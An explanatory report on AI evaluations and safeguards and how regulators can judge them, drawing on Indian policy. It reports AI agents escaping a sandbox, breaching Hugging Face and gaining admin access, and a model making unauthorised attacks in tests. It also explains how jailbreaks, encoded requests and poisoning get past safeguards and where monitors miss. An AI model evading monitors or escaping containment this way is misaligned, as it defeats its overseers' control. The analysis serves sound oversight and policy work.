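# Technical measures against AI risk, and whether regulators can judge if they are suitable

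## What are technical measures for AI risk, and what must a regulator decide?

A technical measure against AI risk is a test or protection that engineers apply to an AI system itself. Examples include testing a model before its release, filtering users' requests, confining a program that acts on its own, and marking AI-generated images. Rules about people and organisations, such as a duty to train staff, are not technical measures. Some governments now require technical measures by law. India's rules on synthetic media, for example, require online platforms to deploy "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" against unlawful AI-made content, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's survey of Indian AI law. Someone then has to decide which measures meet that standard.

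Most of the difficulty comes from general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Their behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model produces text, images or code well. Nobody can yet reliably predict from those numbers what a model will do in every situation, so developers and governments learn about it mainly by testing it. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, run the model and alter it. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

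### Evaluations and safeguards

Technical measures come in two kinds: evaluations find out about a risk, and safeguards reduce it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers might check whether a model can find a security flaw in software, whether it misleads users without being told to, or whether a determined attacker could get it to write malicious code it would normally refuse to write. The last of these is an example of red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do, so a model's failure to do a task is weak evidence of safety if testers made little effort.

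A safeguard is a technical measure meant to prevent or limit harm. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where an agent can work without reaching outside systems.

An evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng and Zhu, 2025) reports that three leading companies put enhanced safeguards on new models because their own pre-release tests could not rule out that people might misuse the models to help create biological weapons. Finding out whether those safeguards work requires a separate evaluation.

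A regulator will have many measures to consider. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 proposed mitigations from only 13 documents. The count includes anything an organisation could do about AI risk, not just technical measures, and it doesn't show how many of the proposals work.

### Three groups of risk

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes by using an AI system. Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon is attempting misuse.

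Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against its operators' intentions. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee drafted for India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, give the example of advanced systems that set up covert communication channels and work together in ways their operators did not intend.

The remaining group is harm from ordinary use, which can happen even when no one intends harm and the system works as designed. A familiar example is deception by fake media, as when a user makes a realistic video of a politician as a joke and strangers take it for real. This group overlaps with misuse, since a fraudster could use the same video, and MeitY lists harmful deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real) under malicious use. Viewers face the same problem in both cases, and labels and watermarks are the usual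 technical response.

Other lists group the risks differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) also uses three headings: malicious use, loss of control and malfunction. MeitY has six: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and national security. Most of these fit within the three groups above. Discrimination falls under ordinary use, and much of national security falls under misuse. Systemic risks fit badly. MeitY's examples are market concentration, geopolitical instability and changes in regulation, and no test or filter on an AI system does much to reduce any of them.

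The grouping matters because the danger comes from a different place in each group. A filter on requests is aimed at misuse by the user, so it does little when the request is innocent and the agent goes wrong in carrying it out. A sandbox that confines the agent does not protect someone who watches a fake video.

### Who does what

The developer trains the model and usually builds the first safeguards. The deployer puts the model into a product or service and may add or remove safeguards. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications is a deployer. A technical body is a government unit with the expertise to test AI systems, whether or not it can enforce rules. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties.

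One organisation can hold several of these roles. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, points out that a government department may supply the data for a system, build it, deploy it and use it. The department then judges its own safeguards unless someone outside it does the testing.

India's Guidelines separate testing from enforcement. MeitY wants the country's AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise, while sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India in finance, continue to enforce the law in their own fields. This leaves legal power with bodies that know their industry, but not necessarily AI. MeitY concedes that officials and regulators "often do not have the technical grounding" to assess AI purchases, manage risks or oversee deployment. They will have to rely on what the testers tell them, so it is important to ask the testers the right questions.

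### The question in its official form

In November 2023, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up a subcommittee on AI governance, which worked under an advisory group chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. The subcommittee's report, released for public comment in January 2025, recommended a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY. According to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*, one of the secretariat's proposed tasks was to "examine the suitability of technological measures to address AI related risks". Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* adds that these measures would complement the legal framework.

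Besides examining suitability, the Secretariat would have assessed risks to consumers and society, helped to develop metrics, run a database of AI incidents and sought voluntary commitments on transparency from companies. *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'* (Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, 2025) quotes the staffing plan, which combined existing MeitY officials with officers on loan from other departments and regulators, experts from universities and industry, young professionals and consultants. The subcommittee advised against making the Secretariat a statutory authority at that stage, and in the terms above it would have been a technical body, not a regulator.

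It was less clear what counted as a technological measure. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq, *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, mentions watermarks, labels and automated tools that detect bias or harmful output, and notes that such tools would need periodic review. The report called the general idea a "techno-legal" approach. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, found the term ambiguous. It could mean building legal requirements into AI systems, which puts duties on the companies that make and deploy them, or only giving regulators better software. India has since leaned towards the first meaning. The November Guidelines refer to embedding legal requirements in system design, as does a January 2026 white paper that Public TV reported on.

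The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) also objected that the approach assumed watermarks, platform labels and fact-checking tools would reduce the risks enough. The criticism is fair to the techno-legal passages as the commentators quote them, but it does not fit the Secretariat's task well, because a body that has to examine whether measures are suitable must be free to find that they are not. The Secretariat might not have had that freedom in practice. Dadhich and colleagues feared that a secretariat under ministerial control would favour the government's own AI projects or those of large companies, and proposed oversight by an independent board. The Centre for Internet & Society suggested a cap on the share of industry representatives and full disclosure of experts' affiliations.

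The final Guidelines, which MeitY unveiled on 5 November 2025, replaced the planned Technical Secretariat with an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group, and the AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Measures still have to be judged under the new plan. MeitY recommends, for instance, that technical measures for authenticating content undergo "rigorous testing to ensure that these measures are effective".

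### Four questions inside one

A measure is suitable if it reduces a stated risk enough, in the setting where people use it, at an acceptable cost. A regulator therefore has to decide which risk is at issue, whether the measure works against it, what risk remains, and what the measure costs.

Naming the risk requires a threat model as well as a choice among the three groups. A threat model states who or what could cause the harm, by which steps and with which resources. It should also describe the setting. The January 2025 report, which Dadhich and colleagues quote, observed that risk depends on the context of deployment as well as on what a system can do. The Centre for Internet & Society compares a credit-scoring system that wrongly excludes people with a system that diagnoses disease. Both make predictions, and a regulator could use a common framework to test them, but would have to test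 for different things in each.

Whether a measure works can depend on small details of the setting. MeitY's Guidelines recommend human review at critical decision points as a protection against loss of control, but note that this fails in high-speed algorithmic trading, where the system acts too fast for a person to step in. The Guidelines suggest circuit breakers and automated checks for that case. An inspector who checked only whether human oversight was in place would approve the trading system and miss the problem.

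Residual risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. MeitY gives an example in its discussion of an Indian design for protecting personal data during AI training. The design makes the use of personal data more transparent and easier to audit, but it has only a limited role once training is over. Even if a developer implemented it perfectly, most of the harm that the finished model might do would remain, and MeitY calls for audits and sector rules alongside it.

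Technical measures can have drawbacks beyond their financial cost. The same data-protection design can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks. Tools that trace content to its origin can threaten citizens' privacy, as MeitY also notes. People can also lose access to a service altogether. The Centre for Internet & Society cites a land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh, built on blockchain (a shared digital ledger), that excluded marginalised people and weakened local institutions.

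Testers can supply estimates for all four answers. But testing cannot settle how much reduction is "enough" or which cost is "acceptable", because those are judgements about what the public should have to bear. A technical body can inform these judgements, but the regulator or the legislature has to make them.

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its chatbot has a filter against requests for help with biological weapons. Even if this is true, the regulator cannot tell from it whom the filter is meant to stop. That might be a novice who asks outright, or a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge and asks about it in ordinary technical language. A filter could catch nearly every novice but hardly any biologists. The regulator also cannot tell how well the filter works when someone rewords a refused request, or what happens when that person switches to an open-weight model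 without the developer's filter.

An example with invented figures shows how much is missing. Suppose the chatbot receives ten million requests a day, a hundred of them dangerous, and the filter stops 95 percent of the dangerous ones but also blocks one harmless request in a thousand. Five dangerous requests then get through every day. If a blocked user can try again with the same 5 percent chance each time, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A real attacker would learn from each refusal and might do better, but a developer who closes accounts after a few blocked requests would lower that chance. The filter also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests a day, roughly 105 for each dangerous one it stops, and many of those would come from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. A regulator might well accept that many wrongly blocked requests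 to make a biological weapon harder to build, but the same error rate would be hard to defend in a filter against insults.

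## Which safeguards exist, and which risks do they address?

The filter in that example lets five dangerous requests through every day, but its developer can add other safeguards. Some change what the model learns before anyone uses it. Others check what users ask and what the model does, or protect the computers it runs on.

### Filtering the training data

To guard against misuse, a developer can filter the text a model learns from. Before training starts, the developer runs a program over the text to remove documents on a dangerous subject, such as ways to make a virus spread more easily. A model that has never read about the subject should be poor at helping with it, however cleverly a user words the request.

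*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls the early results promising and cites evidence that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. This is plausible because weapons development draws on rare knowledge, which is easier to filter out than the common words used in insults. The collections are also so large that some dangerous documents will get past the filters. If an attacker planted them, as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave whenever a user enters a particular phrase.

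Filtering is hardest where a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding ability, which is valuable in legitimate work but can also help someone attack computer systems. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, which a company selling a coding model will want the model to be able to do.

### Refusal training

After the main training, developers teach the model how to behave, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate sample answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters mark down answers that would help with a crime, the model learns to decline such requests. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write their own jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them.

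Refusal training targets misuse, but similar methods can reduce the other risks. Raters can reward truthful answers, which helps in ordinary use, or reward an agent for staying within its task. Alignment training is the broader name for teaching a model to act as its developers intend. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, treats it as the first line of defence in guidelines issued in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also advises developers to remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, because each success would reinforce cheating.

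The main weakness of refusal training is that the knowledge stays in the model. The training affects when the model uses that knowledge, and a new kind of request may fall outside the training examples. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of major models about half the time.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can also weaken refusals. Deployers often use it to fit a model to their product. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A developer's test results may therefore not hold after a bank or hospital fine-tunes the model.

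### Classifiers on requests and answers

The filters described earlier are usually classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. A classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the provider blocks everything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Many providers check the answers as well, since a request that looks innocent can still produce a dangerous answer. A classifier is separate from the model, so the provider can update it to catch a new jailbreak without retraining the model.

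An attacker can get around a classifier by splitting a dangerous question into parts that each look harmless, or by writing in a code that the main model can decode but the smaller classifier cannot. A skilled attacker may not need either trick, because a biologist with bad intentions and a vaccine researcher can ask the same question in the same words, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone.

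### Monitors on a model's internal activity

Some classifiers, called activation probes, examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Engineers collect activations from cases where the model misbehaves and from cases where it works normally, then train a small program, the probe, to tell them apart. Running the probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Probes can help against misuse, but they are especially useful against loss of control, where the user's request is innocent and the agent's own account of its work may leave things out.

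OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitoring system checks activations at every token and adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When the system raises an alarm, another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If that model also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence.

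A probe may miss misbehaviour unlike anything in its training examples. OpenAI is still studying how serious this problem is, so it also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. If the probes always missed one type of misbehaviour and the reviewer always recognised it, these random checks would have an even chance of finding it after about 14 occurrences and a 95% chance after 59. They are therefore useful against repeated misbehaviour but offer poor protection against a single escape. OpenAI skips the probes and sends activity straight to the reviewer for its frontier reinforcement learning and its employees' use of its coding agent, Codex.

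There is some evidence that the system works. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, describes a replay of the July incident that OpenAI ran with the new monitors in place. They raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what the agents had done. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet through a gap in its network controls.

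Other monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This works only while the model writes down what it intends. If training penalised a model for admitting that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to leave out the admission and cheat anyway. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning.

### Monitoring use and vetting users

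Providers can also look for patterns across many conversations. Over several weeks, one person might ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure, with no single request standing out. A provider that spots the pattern can close the account.

In the earlier invented example, twenty attempts with a 5% chance each gave an attacker a 64% chance of success. If the provider closes an account after three blocked requests, the attacker has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of succeeding before losing the account. Someone who can open seven accounts gets 21 attempts and a 66% chance, so a ban does little unless the provider can stop the same person from opening new accounts. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy somewhat, and may detect a dangerous answer only after the user has received it.

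Access tiers let legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, do work that a filter would otherwise block. The provider offers a less restricted version to people who have proved who they are and why they need it, which makes it easier to keep strict filters for everyone else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) describes a training method that could support such tiers. The method concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, and the developer can delete that part from the public version and keep it for trusted users. Vetting fails if a trusted user turns out to be malicious or if someone steals that user's login.

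### Limits on agents and protection of weights

Deployers can limit which files, accounts and websites an agent reaches, and can require a person to approve any action that would be hard to undo. An agent without access to email, for example, cannot leak a document by email, whatever its training or instructions. These limits help against loss of control and against prompt injection, a form of misuse in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

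Limiting an agent's permissions is difficult because the agent needs access to be useful, and permissions that look safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private files and open web pages could send those files to a stranger. Sandboxes restrict access more strictly, though agents have sometimes escaped from them.

Some controls stop an agent that has already gone wrong. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a control room from which OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch.

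Developers of closed models also have to protect the weights (the model's parameters). Someone who steals them can run the model without the provider's filters, monitors or account checks. Developers usually encrypt the weights, strictly limit which staff have access, and limit how much data can leave the servers. Outside hackers and dishonest employees are the familiar threats, but the model itself may now be another. According to Diario TI, the agents in the July incident also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

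### Matching safeguards to risks

SAC/TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, is an official attempt to pair risks with technical measures. It separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people use it, divides these into seven groups, and lists measures for each. The table sets some of the measures from version 1.0 beside the safeguards described above. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025.

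| Risk | Main safeguards | Related measures from SAC/TC260 | Common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a novice who asks openly | Refusal training, classifiers, account bans | Remove features open to abuse | Jailbreaks, new accounts |
| Misuse by an expert who asks in technical language | Data filtering, access tiers, monitoring of use | Exclude sensitive weapons data from training; trace the end use of AI systems | Fine-tuning, stolen logins |
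| Misuse of stolen weights | Encryption, limits on staff access | Secure development standards | Insiders, flaws in the servers |
| Hijacking of an agent by hidden instructions | Limits on permissions, classifiers on what the agent reads | Keep services within a preset scope | Harmful combinations of permissions |
| Loss of control | Alignment training, internal monitors, sandboxes | Filter training data and verify outputs | Unfamiliar misbehaviour, gaps in isolation |
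| Deception by realistic fake media | Labels, watermarks, detectors | Label outputs clearly; develop detection technology | Removal of the mark |
| False or biased answers in ordinary use | Better training data, checks on answers | Filter wrong and biased data; identify untruthful outputs | Errors that the checks do not cover |

The Chinese framework is most useful where it is specific. An inspector can search a training dataset for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data, although the search will never be complete. A measure such as constantly improving the explainability of AI is much harder to inspect, because a developer could always claim to be doing so. The framework also places loss of control among ethical risks, next to discrimination. Filtering data and verifying outputs are reasonable measures against biased answers, but they would do little to stop an agent from copying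 itself to another computer.

### Defence in depth

Every safeguard in the table can fail, so developers combine them, an approach called defence in depth. If one layer misses a danger, another may catch it, but combining layers helps much less if they tend to miss the same dangers.

Suppose a dangerous request has to pass three layers, and each on its own misses 10% of such requests. If the failures are independent, the share that passes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If instead a request that gets past one layer has a 50% chance of passing each of the next, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 25 then get through instead of one, although the first layer still misses only 10%.

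The second assumption is often closer to the truth, because a developer may train the model's refusals and the classifier on the same collection of known jailbreaks, and a new jailbreak can then get past both. The difference matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for a 50% chance of getting through when that chance is 0.1%, but only 28 when it is 2.5%.

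If a developer adds a fourth layer that misses 10% and fails independently of the others, the remaining risk would fall to a tenth. If that layer misses 10% overall but half of what gets past the others, it only halves the risk. Reducing the first layer's miss rate from 10% to 5% would also halve it. A layer that works differently, such as a limit on permissions behind a text classifier, may therefore reduce the risk more than another text classifier. Each extra layer can also block harmless requests. If three layers each block one harmless request in a thousand, together they could block almost three in a thousand.

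A regulator should therefore be wary of a developer who reports a miss rate for each layer and multiplies them together. A better method is to measure how many of the attacks that got past one layer also get past the next.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection whose importance changes over a model's life: alignment, monitoring, sandboxing and system-level controls. During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitors and gives the model no live internet access. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once employees and then the public use the model, because it needs wider access to be helpful. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each new stage.

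This is a sensible way to choose layers, because a sandbox suitable for training would make a public product useless. But it also gives a model more freedom just as OpenAI starts to rely more on its good behaviour. The later combination of layers will be weaker than it looks unless the earlier stages provide strong evidence of alignment. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

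### Why open-weight models lose most of their layers

Most of these layers depend on the developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests with classifiers, monitor accounts and restrict access by tier. When a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own computers without these controls. They can also leave out any classifier that came with the model. Protecting the weights no longer serves a purpose, and the developer cannot recall the copies if a serious problem appears later.

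Refusal training comes with the weights, but Maiwald and colleagues cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored the abilities such training had suppressed. Data filtering lasts longer because the model never learned the material. It is often the only safeguard that still gives much protection against misuse.

Open-weight models are easier to safeguard against risks other than misuse. A hospital that runs one can add its own classifiers, put its agents in a sandbox and limit their permissions. Unlike someone who plans to misuse the model, the hospital wants these safeguards to work. Open weights also help outside researchers study models and find faults.

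Filters on closed models may only delay misuse if open-weight models soon reach the same ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government technical body, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

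### How well data filtering lasts

The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited data filtering as a reason to release weights openly. It summarises an AISI study by Maiwald and colleagues that tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn to fill in missing parts of the chain of amino acids that makes up a protein, and can then predict how a mutation will affect the protein. This ability is useful in medicine, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

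Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others. The effect of filtering also grew with model size. Going from the smallest to the largest model improved predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much with filtering as without it, but 99% as much for other proteins.

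The average hides large differences between viruses. In the mutation test, the largest model's clearest loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. It fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so the average should not reassure a regulator whose main worry is a flu pandemic.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the omitted viral proteins. Even the largest model regained its lost performance on viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of 47 to 79 dollars. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models. A smaller model, with 650 million parameters, had recovered its performance on influenza A by the first check, after at most about two dollars' worth of computing at the study's prices.

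Earlier work on ordinary language models seemed more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that models whose training data had been filtered to remove text on potentially dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning designed to restore that knowledge, far more than refusal training withstands. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about 50 dollars, so data filtering can still be cheap to undo.

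The attacker's real costs may be higher, because the estimates assume someone who knows how to fine-tune a model and leave out the work of finding and preparing the missing data. That work is a small obstacle for proteins, since most of the data is public, but it could be a larger one for secret or scattered knowledge. But there may also be cheaper attacks that Maiwald and colleagues did not try. Scale AI, working with Princeton University and others, found that harmful knowledge may persist in the inner layers of a filtered biological model, where common techniques can recover it.

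The AISI study has other limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which predicts viral proteins relatively poorly even without filtering. They trained for fewer steps than the original developers did, and longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering. Most importantly, they measured how well models predict the properties of viral proteins, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate from such scores the risk that someone will make a dangerous virus.

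### Rebuilding a restricted tool

If publishing weights is risky, a developer can keep them private and give access only to vetted users. Some developers of biological AI tools also withhold details of how they built their tools, partly to limit misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). This protection works only if other people can't build the tools themselves. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful tools.

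In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how far agents can already do this. The researchers gave agents training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip and either the full paper describing a tool or only its abstract. The agents had no internet access. The researchers then compared one function of the rebuilt tool with the same function of the original.

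All four agents matched or nearly matched a closed-source molecule design tool on the share of designs that were chemically valid, but that share was already so high that it could barely distinguish a good copy from an excellent one. The best attempt at ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and scored 112.5% of the original's result. Opus 5 averaged 101% even when it had only the abstract. The average cost per attempt was about $13 for the molecule tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

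No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores, but it had made a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that could design new ones. Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60% of the original score but produced almost none of the sheet-like structures common in natural proteins. Limited computing time may have held the agents back as much as limited skill, because the original developers' training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same kind of chip.

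Some agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN, whose code is public. An automated check found signs of memorization in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN and 3 of 24 attempts at the closed-source tool. The result for the closed-source tool is therefore harder to explain by memory alone, although the agents may have seen the tool's published paper during training.

Refusals gave some protection, as Claude Fable 5 declined the task when the researchers tried it. But two of the four agents that took part, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, run on open-weight models, so a refusal by one company's model would not stop a determined user.

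The study means that a developer cannot show a regulator that a tool is under control just by showing that its code and weights are private. But the agents did not have to find their own training data, which suggests that controlling access to data could be another safeguard. Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more work on such controls for dangerous biological data. The protein study offers some support, since models that had not trained on a viral family did not readily learn to predict it from other families. These controls would work best for new data, because most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

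## What can evaluations show about an AI system?

The coding agents rebuilt ProteinMPNN when researchers asked them to. The study did not test whether an agent would take on such work unasked, or whether a person with little training in biology would get further with an agent than without one. Evaluators use a capability test to measure what a system can do, a tendency test to measure what it does when it has a choice, and an uplift test to measure how much it helps a person. A model may be able to break into a company's network but never try to unless someone tells it to. That would reassure a regulator worried about loss of control, but not one worried about misuse.

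### How testers run each kind

AISI's cybersecurity evaluations are typical capability tests. The testers give the model access to a simulated computer system in which they have hidden a "flag", a string of letters and numbers. To reach it, the model has to do what an attacker would, such as exploit a security flaw. Scoring is easy because a flag is either right or wrong. AISI used 95 of these tasks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also ran a simulated multi-stage attack on a company, which GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

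METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability as a length of time. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and average about five years of relevant experience. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, roughly following the curve P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ). P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If k is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks.

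In a tendency test, the testers put the model in a situation where it could misbehave, without asking it to. Because a model's behaviour varies, they run the test many times and count how often the model misbehaves. AISI did this in 2026 with simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other systems depend on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, because real work may offer far fewer opportunities to misbehave than a simulation built to provide them.

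In an uplift test, researchers usually divide human volunteers at random into two groups, give both the same task and internet access, and let only one group use the model. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be irresponsible, so the task is a harmless one that needs similar skills. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

These trials are slow, and small ones can easily miss an important effect. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model and 18 of 100 succeed with it. The difference is 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18. The result is therefore compatible with the model having no effect, but also with it nearly tripling the success rate. A developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift, so a regulator should ask how large an effect the trial could have missed.

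### Why failure proves less than success

If a model finds the flag by the intended route, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the instructions may also have been unclear, or the model may have lacked a tool, refused to help or run out of computing time. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

The number of attempts greatly affects an evaluation's result. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, testers who stop after ten have an 82% chance of seeing only failures. Over 200 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, which is all an attacker needs if they can tell which attempt worked.

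Computing budgets have a similar effect. Testers normally cap how many tokens an agent may use on a task, to limit cost. AISI found in mid-2026 that raising the cap changes an agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and even how fast frontier models appear to improve. A rate of progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cap. In February 2026 AISI estimated that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since performed well above even the faster trend.

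The right budget depends on the threat model. A few hundred dollars' worth of computing might be enough to test what a lone fraudster could do, but not what a state could do. The threat model also determines how much testers should do to elicit a model's abilities in other ways, such as improving its instructions, giving it better tools or training it further on similar tasks. They should make these adjustments on practice tasks and measure the result on fresh ones. Otherwise, the model may do well only because they fitted their methods to the test.

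Showing that a model cannot do something is harder than showing that it can, but testers can build a reasonable case. They can give the model more help than any likely attacker would have, such as hints or part of the solution, and see whether it still fails. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguments of this kind about offensive cyber abilities. The conclusion can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because someone may later build better tools for it.

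In August 2026, OpenAI treated its test results as a lower bound on what its forthcoming Astra model could do. After internal tests, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 3 September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, meaning that, with suitable tools, it could find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have tightened security about four weeks later.

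### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose testers give an agent 300 tasks, chosen at random from the work it will do, and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number of trials with no failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

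A rate just under 1% could still be far too high. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day would misbehave almost 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

Even the 1% figure holds only if the trials are independent and the testers notice every failure. If the 300 trials are really 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, they provide little more information than 30 trials would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 10%. If the testers' monitor catches only half the failures, a 1% limit on detected failures becomes a 2% limit on actual ones.

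The calculation is also of very little use for predicting what an attacker can do. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a safeguard. A test with 300 random phrasings has only a 0.3% chance of including one that works, so the safeguard will almost certainly get a perfect score. But an attacker can copy a jailbreak that someone else has posted and use it repeatedly, rather than trying phrasings at random. For misuse, it is more useful to know how much effort a skilled person needs to find a failure, which tests of safeguards try to measure.

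### Testing with and without safeguards

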